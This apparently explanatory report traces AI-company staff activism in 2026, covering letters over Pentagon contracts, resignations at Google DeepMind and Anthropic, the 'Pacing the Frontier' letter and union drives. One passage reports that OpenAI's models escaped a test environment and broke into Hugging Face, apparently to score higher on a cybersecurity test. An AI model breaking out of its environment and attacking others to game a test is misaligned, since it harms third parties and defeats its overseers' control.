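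Google's best choice depends on what it expects OpenAI to do. Let q be the probability Google assigns to OpenAI refusing. Refusing is then worth 4q to Google on average, and giving way is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Google should refuse only if q is above two-thirds. At q = 50%, refusing is worth 2 and giving way is worth 2.5, so Google gives way. OpenAI reasons the same way, and each company gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had refused.

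The letter was meant to raise q, each company's estimate of the chance that the other would refuse. If Google came to think there was an 80% chance of OpenAI refusing, Google's expected payoff would be 3.2 from refusing and 2.8 from accepting the terms, so refusing would become the better choice without anyone's values changing. The letter also had to be public, because Google needed to know both that OpenAI's staff opposed the terms and that OpenAI had seen the same opposition at Google.

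This argument is weakened by the fact that employees signed the letter but executives make the decision. An OpenAI researcher's signature shows what that researcher wants, but it raises Google's estimate of q only if Google's executives expect Altman to follow his staff. The 93 signatures gave them little reason to expect that.

The argument also assumes that executives would rather refuse together than win the work alone. Suppose being the only supplier is worth 5 to a company instead of 3. Giving way is then better whether the rival refuses (5 against 4) or gives way too (2 against 0). Reassuring Google that OpenAI will refuse no longer helps, because Google then expects to get the whole contract by giving way. Employees could still change the result by making a company lose something if it gives way, for example by resigning. A loss of more than 1 point would make refusing better if the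 rival also refused, and a loss of more than 2 would make it better in every case. Without such a threat, a letter works only on executives who already want roughly what the signers want.

Another company, Elon Musk's xAI, had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, although Axios reported that its model, Grok, was not seen as a full replacement for Claude. As more companies build good enough models, the military needs only one willing company to get what it wants. This resembles the unilateralist's curse with companies in place of people, except that companies competing for contracts are not acting only for the common good.

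### OpenAI's contract and the changes to it

On Thursday evening, Altman told his staff in a memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's opposition to mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, and called the dispute "an issue for the whole industry". The signers briefly appeared to have what they wanted, a statement of OpenAI's position from its head. But Altman also said in the memo that he was looking for a deal, and OpenAI reached one on Friday, hours after the administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

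Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, said the AI companies could have "closed ranks" but had let the administration play them off against one another. The signers had warned of something close to this. However, not knowing where the others stood can't explain what OpenAI did, because Anthropic had publicly announced its refusal. Either Altman doubted that a joint refusal would hold, or he thought OpenAI was better off with a contract.

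OpenAI denied that it had given way. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The company claimed that its contract had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. It had also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and it opposed the label on Anthropic. By its own account, OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's wording and protected the limits by other means, an option missing from the table.

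The published wording only partly supports this. The Pentagon could use the models for "all lawful purposes". The contract barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but did so by reference to existing legal authorities. These clauses mostly repeated the law, and Amodei's complaint was that the law allowed too much surveillance.

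OpenAI also relied on practical controls. It would run the models only on cloud servers, keep its own safety filters and involve engineers with security clearances. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, which the contract did not allow. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* nevertheless described the contract as allowing autonomous "kill chains", the steps from choosing a target to attacking it. The published clause neither permits these outright nor bans them in all cases, so much depends on how well OpenAI's technical controls work.

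Some employees objected publicly. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted that he did not think the deal "was worth it", and nearly 500,000 people viewed the post (Beatrice Nolan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, 2026). Staff and outside analysts wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report to concerned employees. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time, and somebody chalked criticism on the pavement by OpenAI's San Francisco offices.

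Altman then told staff that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the agreement. He said the company had been trying to calm the dispute, but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He did not say that making a deal had been wrong.

On 2 March OpenAI announced new terms stating that its systems "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban covered personal data bought from commercial sources, which addressed the gap Amodei had described. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the change a significant improvement with respect to surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

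Employee protest probably helped bring about these terms, though customers and outside lawyers were complaining at the same time. The revised contract was closer to what the signers had asked for than the original was. OpenAI changed the contract within days, while it was still trying to persuade staff and the public that the deal was responsible, so reopening one clause was much easier than giving up the work.

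The changes did not satisfy everyone. On 7 March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and operations in OpenAI's robotics division, announced that she had resigned. Oreskovic (2026) quotes her as saying that AI had an important role in national security. She objected that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). OpenAI responded that she was not a researcher and had not been head of all robotics, which was accurate but did not address her complaint.

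### Google's letter and Google's contract

Google had been returning to military work for some time. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles, and in July it announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (Kelly, 2025). By the spring of 2026 Google had made Gemini available to the Pentagon's three million staff on unclassified systems and was negotiating over classified ones.

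Some employees tried to stop the deal privately. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, wrote a 25-page counterproposal. According to his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, experts in military and surveillance law praised it, and Demis Hassabis, who then ran the lab, passed it to senior policy staff, who did not pursue it. Turner also says that senior management insisted Google would not sign. This is only his account, but if it is true, employees who trusted their managers had less reason to organise while there was still time.

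On 27 April more than 600 Google employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. Many of them worked at DeepMind, and more than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to L'Orient Today's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes".

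This demand went further than the February letter, which had objected to two uses. The signers argued that Google could not enforce any such limit on a classified network, where harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". If they are right, banning particular uses would achieve little, and the only limit Google can check is its own decision not to supply the model. The demand has a real drawback, because it would also rule out harmless classified work such as translating documents.

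Google signed the contract the next day, The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* reported. It allows "any lawful government purpose". The parties agreed that the technology is not meant, and "should not be used", for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. But Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful uses, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

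The legal experts interviewed in Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) considered Google's terms weaker than OpenAI's. Bullock said that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance, while Google's gave none. He also read Google's contract as requiring the company to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

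Google defended the deal. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology, according to TechYes' *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. A memo also said Google "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. Spokeswoman Jenn Crider said the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*.

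In February, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported. Google's reviews can still stop a project, at least when it is plainly a weapon. General-purpose models are harder to judge, since the same model can be used to summarise a report or help choose a target.

By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan anonymously. Google did not withdraw.

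### Why the 2018 result was not repeated

About 1,000 signatures would be roughly 0.5% of Google's workforce, a tenth of the share that signed against Maven. The low number needs explaining separately from why management ignored those who signed.

Rival suppliers are the most common explanation for management's firmness, but they can't be the whole explanation. Google could argue that its refusal would change little, since on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). But other contractors were also available for Maven, and Google still left.

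Google risked more by refusing in 2026 than it had in 2018, when it let a small contract run out and kept the rest of its business. In 2026 the government had just told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Google also had far more defence business to lose, including a share of a $9 billion cloud contract, according to The Next Web. In the two-company game, OpenAI had already given way, so Google was left to choose between payoffs of 0 and 2.

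Bad publicity had also become less of a threat to Google. In 2018 Google drew the headlines, and the backlash was probably one reason it gave up Maven. In 2026 much of the public anger had already fallen on OpenAI two months earlier. The anonymous researcher thought Google was hoping people had moved on.

Layoffs may have made employees more cautious. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that cost-cutting had weakened staff and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter lists large job cuts across the industry in early 2026, including 40% of the staff at the payments company Block, though it mentions doubts about how many of these cuts AI caused. Google is not among its examples, and nobody has shown that fear of layoffs kept people from signing.

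The explanation fits ordinary engineers better than the people with the most leverage. Rival labs were hiring Google's top AI researchers, including a co-lead of Gemini, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Researchers with such offers have little reason to fear a layoff. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, said less kindly that Google's AI staff were paid enough to take any position they liked.

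Google had also made it harder for employees to find each other. The Maven protest began with a post on the company's internal social network, and Laura Nolan said that Google responded by shutting down the network and many internal mailing lists. She no longer worked there, so some of her account is probably second-hand. But the anonymous researcher independently said that many colleagues did not know about the contract in May, and that some had never heard of the letter, because there was no internal communication about either. This lack of communication is the best-supported explanation for the low number of signatures.

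Google deserves some sympathy here, because employees' leaks had given management a reason to tell them less. A company spokesperson told the BBC that Google uses "a consistent process" to review public-sector contracts and that employees can raise ethical concerns through "dedicated channels" without retaliation. Such channels let individual employees complain to management, but employees can't use them to find out how many of their colleagues agree.

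The change to the AI Principles probably mattered less than it seems. Intelligibberish's *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work* (2026) quotes a post co-written by Hassabis that justified the change by "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Without the pledge, employees could no longer accuse Google of breaking its own published rule, but the Maven protesters had won before Google wrote any such rule. The change matters more as evidence that management had already decided to seek military work fourteen months before the letter reached Pichai.

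In 2024, following sit-ins, Google had also fired US employees who protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, published by HR NEWS, recounts that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, learned about Nimbus because of the firings and later became an organiser. The firings may well have discouraged other people. Antena 3's *Val de demisii la Google din cauza contractelor pentru folosirea AI*, which relays the BBC's reporting from October 2026, quotes "people are afraid to speak" in its headline. However, signing a letter is much milder than occupying an office, and Google's assurance about retaliation would cover the letter if the company keeps to it.

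The 2026 signers also had only one day, while the Maven protesters had about three months between the news spreading inside Google and the company's decision to leave the project. The Maven protesters wanted Google to cancel the contract at once, but Google could largely satisfy them by not renewing it. After their one day, the 2026 signers needed Google to break with a customer that had just shown how it treated companies that refused.

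### From a joint letter to individual resignations

Several people left one by one after the letter failed. At Google in 2018 and OpenAI in 2024, individuals had disclosed or refused something before their colleagues acted together, but in 2026 much of the lone dissent followed the joint action. Turner resigned in June. In the same month, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026), a Google director quit over the military contracts and said management had lost its "moral compass". By August, Axios was reporting that multiple employees had publicly cited the April deal as their reason for leaving.

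Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, wrote in April that he felt "incredibly ashamed" and left in October. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports his view that current models are "not robust enough" for such uses and that Google has little ability to monitor them after delivery. His objection is mostly technical, so someone who supports the military could share it.

Liguori resigned later that month. Her work on using AI to run electricity grids was far removed from weapons, but she objected to Google's work with the Israeli military as well as the Pentagon. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, notes that she left over current contracts rather than fears of a future AI catastrophe. She had tried most of the milder options first. She helped to organise a demonstration outside the London office in February, and after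 Google signed in April she used sick leave and holiday to stop working for a while. DeepMind's UK staff voted to unionise in May (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Liguori eventually decided that petitions were not enough and said, "We should have gone on strike this year."

The resignations had not changed Google's position by 1 December, when *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) described the company's military contracts as still expanding. Resigning let employees stop contributing to work they thought was wrong, but it also removed the colleagues most willing to organise the next protest.

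## Pacing the Frontier and a public resignation at Anthropic, 2026

On 28 July 2026, three months after Google signed its classified contract over its employees' objections, staff at several AI companies published a letter asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI development. Some of their managers welcomed it, and Anthropic's chief executive was among the more than 1,100 people who signed. Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also signed, resigned and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". By the end of that week the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed some form of slowdown. The resignation got far more attention than the letter, but it is hard to tell how much either changed what the companies did.

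### A request for tools, not a pause

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that leading AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" that AI would then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not define these tools, but one obvious need is a way to verify that a rival company or country has slowed down.

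The workers wanted the option of a pause, with somebody outside the companies to support it. They did not ask for a pause or for any company to change what it was doing. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "They don't want a pause" to Beatrice Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

The signers addressed a government because, in their view, competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. If that is right, the companies would need a way to check and enforce a deal, because reassuring one another would not be enough. A private agreement among competitors might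 also break antitrust law, which is another reason to involve the government.

The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Anthropic had asked AI companies in June, before the breach, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. The breach probably persuaded more people to sign the letter, and it made politicians and journalists more likely to listen.

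A copy of the list posted online on the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the 1,134, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August, so about 86% of those people had signed by the end of the first day, before most of the press coverage.

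Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The percentages are rough because the workforce figures come from LinkedIn and some of the Google signers worked outside DeepMind. Even so, the share at OpenAI was more than twice as large as for the February letter on military use. Anthropic's chief executive had signed and the company supported the letter, yet about 90% of its staff had not signed, which is some evidence against heavy pressure to join in.

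### Who signed, and why so many could

The signers included some of the most senior people in the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed with several of his co-founders, including Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, who by then ran a rival company, added his name within days.

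Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic said its own research on AI systems improving themselves pointed to the same need. OpenAI was vaguer about timing. It said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

Zvi, who strongly supports the letter, attributes its broad support to three choices in the wording. The letter separates preparing for a slowdown from starting one, uses "pace" instead of "pause" or "stop", and does not spell out that many signers fear human extinction. As a result, people could sign whether they thought a slowdown was already overdue or might never be necessary.

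The 70 public comments that accompanied the first list show how much the people who signed this wording disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might soon be urgent. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good if governments did it carelessly, but signed because he would rather they planned it than improvised in a crisis. Dylan Moore, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead.

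The letter therefore showed that more than 1,300 people wanted a plan, but not how many wanted to use it. Some journalists missed this distinction. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Gao would gladly have urged this, but Hadfield had not.

Broad wording makes signatures weaker evidence of danger, because people can reasonably sign a broad request under almost any view of how great the danger is. As a hypothetical example, suppose 60% of a company's researchers would sign a request for contingency planning if AI were dangerously out of control, and 50% would sign it if things were going fairly well. A signature would be only 1.2 times as likely in the dangerous case, so it would be almost no evidence of which case is real. Suppose also that 20% would sign a demand to stop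 training at once in the dangerous case, but only 2% otherwise. Far fewer people would sign that demand, but each signature would be much stronger evidence, because it would be ten times as likely in the dangerous case.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, criticised the statement clause by clause. He objected to the opening, in which the signers say that AI could create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it in that way.

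Soares also thought that a politician might take "emerging risks" to mean AI models that break out of test environments, while many signers meant AI systems that could eventually replace humanity. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Zvi preferred that wording too, but he thought the letter would have lost many signatures if it had included the word "stop". Soares was still glad that the statement existed, and both he and Zvi assumed that people had fought over the text behind the scenes.

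### Dissent with the chief executive's signature

Employees who jointly ask a government for something are taking collective action, whoever else signs. They are dissenting only if their employer disagrees with them, and Anthropic clearly did not. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, so an OpenAI researcher who signed it was asking for something her employer had helped write.

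Signing the letter was closer to dissent at Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, complained that rival labs' public discussion was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". The 62 people at Meta who had signed by then were publicly taking a different position. A few signers elsewhere criticised their own company in the comments. Swante Scholz of Google worried that it was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Signing anonymously did not necessarily mean that someone was afraid of their managers, since dozens of the anonymous signers worked at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed under his own name.

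People impressed by the letter valued it mainly for showing agreement between competitors. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that such a strong consensus among bitter rivals was "a warning that we really ought to pay attention to". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. The February letter about military AI had a similar aim.

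*Pacing the Frontier* had a better chance of achieving it, because its signatories included some of the people who make the companies' decisions. But signing committed them to nothing, so a company would sign whether it sincerely wanted a joint slowdown or intended to race for as long as it could.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers had already pointed to competition, which is a reasonable defense for not stopping alone but does not excuse them from smaller steps. Schulman wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved. They could also have offered to let outsiders inspect their work, as Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to do in September.

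Other critics suspected that the largest companies wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out. The Next Web calls this a charge, not a proven motive, and the incentive is less clear than it seems, because a limit on the most advanced models would bind the leading companies first and give others time to catch up. The charge would be stronger if the new tools turned into licences that only large companies could afford. OpenAI had also joined a letter, dated 24 July, in which Microsoft, Nvidia and more than 200 other companies defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Defending these models does not fit a simple plan to shut out competitors, though it also shows how easily a company can support two letters that point in different directions.

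The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signers had called for an international effort for roughly this reason, but they did not explain how to get China to agree.

The signers risked very little by signing the letter, and it put no pressure on their employers. According to Zvi, the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, who usually have the most leverage. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Claude's base models, signed it. If people like him had threatened to stop working, Anthropic would have had to respond. But the letter contained no threat, and a threat would have achieved nothing at Anthropic or OpenAI, since both already agreed with the letter.

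### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was one of the many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, which he signed in July. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry.

In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports that the researcher wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He believed Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as careful. He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or to "call for different conditions".

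Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon's claim in the post that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. He said that executives and senior researchers toned this down for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately".

His argument was less sensational than the headlines. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected that incentives would eventually force it to cut corners if the race went on. He offered no evidence of misconduct. Axios' editors called the warnings by Coxon and his colleagues "impossible to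 validate or appraise", which critics had also said about the 2024 letter on the right to warn.

Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which a slowdown might make less valuable. Giving up money makes it more likely that he meant what he said, but it isn't evidence that he was right.

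Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's post drew 6.1 million when he left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint about neglected safety. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about one million views in two days. Leike was much better known in the field than Coxon, and the arguments were much the same.

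Lichtenberg suggests that the public had become more willing to listen. Americans had turned against new data centres earlier in the year, and the Hugging Face breach was still recent. He also mentions availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea, did not assume that the claim was false. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is no evidence that Coxon had a better case than Leike or Sharma.

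### The group chat in public

Three of Coxon's former colleagues at Anthropic supported him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to ensure that AI far more intelligent than people reliably does what its developers intend. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher, wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

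People at other companies followed within days. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to "slow down". Andreas Kirsch, the Google DeepMind researcher who had criticised the company's military contract, wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all".

According to The Irish Times, Anthropic employees had been discussing the same worries before Coxon left. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote in a group chat after he resigned. "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called it a good thing. The report draws on a dozen employees at several companies but gives no figure for how many of their colleagues agreed. People who thought Coxon was exaggerating had less reason to be in those chats or to talk to a reporter.

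Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, attributed the earlier silence to a fear of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". Coxon said that senior researchers publicly claimed to be calmer than they were. If so, that would be a mild case of preference falsification. But the silence was far from complete. Hubinger, Marks, Steele and Kirsch had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name. In the July comments, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, had called building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI at 5%.

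Anyone could already look up this view, but now the people who held it could also see that millions of others were listening and that colleagues who spoke up got support. A researcher with the same fear no longer had to wonder whether she would be the only person at her company to admit it.

The people who spoke after Coxon did not decide to do so independently, since speaking becomes easier once a few colleagues have spoken, as threshold models of joining predict. They copied his timing and frankness, but their July signatures show that they were worried before he resigned, so they were not simply borrowing his opinion. It would be wrong to count their statements as new evidence of the danger that appeared in September, or to dismiss them as following a trend.

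The letter *Pacing the Frontier* showed that many people at rival companies shared a mild position. Coxon, who resigned publicly and didn't need anyone else's agreement, stated a much stronger position and found out that some of the signers held it too. A letter written to attract a thousand signatures could hardly have revealed this, because the stronger position would have driven many signers away.

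That freedom carries the usual risk of acting alone. Coxon publicly repeated what other people had said in private, without naming them but apparently without asking them either. The colleagues quoted in the press were pleased, but those who had confided their fears and wanted them kept private had no say.

### What moved the companies

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed that AI companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries coordinate with one another, and that governments eventually reach an international agreement that includes China. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, Altman agreed the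 same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

It is tempting to credit Coxon, but the order of events in the preceding months suggests that other causes were already at work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
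| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier*; Anthropic and OpenAI endorse it |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist calls for voluntary slowdowns |
| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation |
| 12 September | Amodei says progress must slow; Altman and Musk agree |

OpenAI's position predates the resignation. Two days earlier, Pachocki wrote in an essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) had also covered the essay by the morning of 8 September. Altman told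 his staff almost the same thing as Pachocki at a meeting that week. On the Saturday he added that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks".

The question is more open for Anthropic. The company had supported preparations for a slowdown since June, but Amodei's statement that progress must actually slow went further than the July letter. His reasons were that AI was advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that recent incidents, above all the Hugging Face breach, showed that companies did not fully control their models. He said he had become convinced "over the last few months". Writing 3,800 words and committing his company to admitting outside evaluators may also have taken him longer than four days.

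But a chief executive has little reason to admit that an employee who had just quit pressured him into acting, as Pichai's remarks after Maven also suggested. Coxon had accused Anthropic by name, shortly before it hoped to sell shares to the public. Six people told The New York Times that some AI workers were urging senior executives to pause development, and the newspaper describes workers doing so after Coxon's post. It is quite possible that Amodei published sooner, or wrote more strongly, because of this pressure, but nobody has produced evidence that he would otherwise have stayed silent.

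The letter's influence is also hard to isolate. Amodei's title repeats its central phrase and Altman used the phrase in his reply, but it may well have started with the companies rather than their employees. Anthropic had already argued in June, according to Nolan, that the world lacked the tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, and OpenAI had helped with the letter's wording. The letter probably made it easier for each chief executive to speak in September, because they all knew by then that senior people at the other companies agreed. It does not contain the promise of outside evaluators or anything as specific.

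Coxon's effect on politicians is easier to see. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg found no comparable reaction to earlier resignations. Some members of Congress had begun to address the risk before September. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, had connected the July letter to a proposed bill for an AI kill switch.

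The signers had addressed their request to the US government, which was less receptive. According to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The employees had asked for an international effort because their companies could not slow down alone, but the two governments it most needed had both reacted badly.

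The companies had done more, but not all of it slowed development. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training over the summer while they investigated what their models had done. On 28 August OpenAI began training a new model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable released model. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed Amodei's whole plan. Anthropic and OpenAI's firmest commitment in September was to let in outside evaluators, who can report how fast a company is moving but can't make it slow down.

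Some employees concluded that they needed something stronger than another letter. Two people told The New York Times that colleagues joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff and encouraged people staying in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage".

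## Unions, strikes and conditional pledges

None of the letters from 2024 to 2026 committed its signers to do anything if a company said no. Some employees have tried to go further by forming a union that could call a strike or by designing pledges to stop work or resign together. By early December 2026 none of these efforts had led to a strike, but they show what employees would have to agree on and how far the law would protect them.

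### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The campaign at DeepMind's London office began in February 2025, when Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by Wired. The organisers want the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite to represent staff jointly. For that they need recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with the unions as representatives of everyone in the group they cover, including non-members.

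In early May 2026, the CWU's members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, Computer Weekly reported. This is weak evidence of what the whole office wants, because only union members voted, and the CWU wrote of "unprecedented numbers" joining but gave no figure. A DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize", which was true in the sense that the roughly 1,000 staff the unions hoped to represent had not voted as a whole.

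CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) lists two demands: a right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent body to oversee ethics. Wired reported that staff also intend to demand that Google withdraw from its agreements with the US and Israeli militaries. A right of refusal would protect an engineer assigned to a targeting system, but it would have done little for Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October, because her work did not involve weapons.

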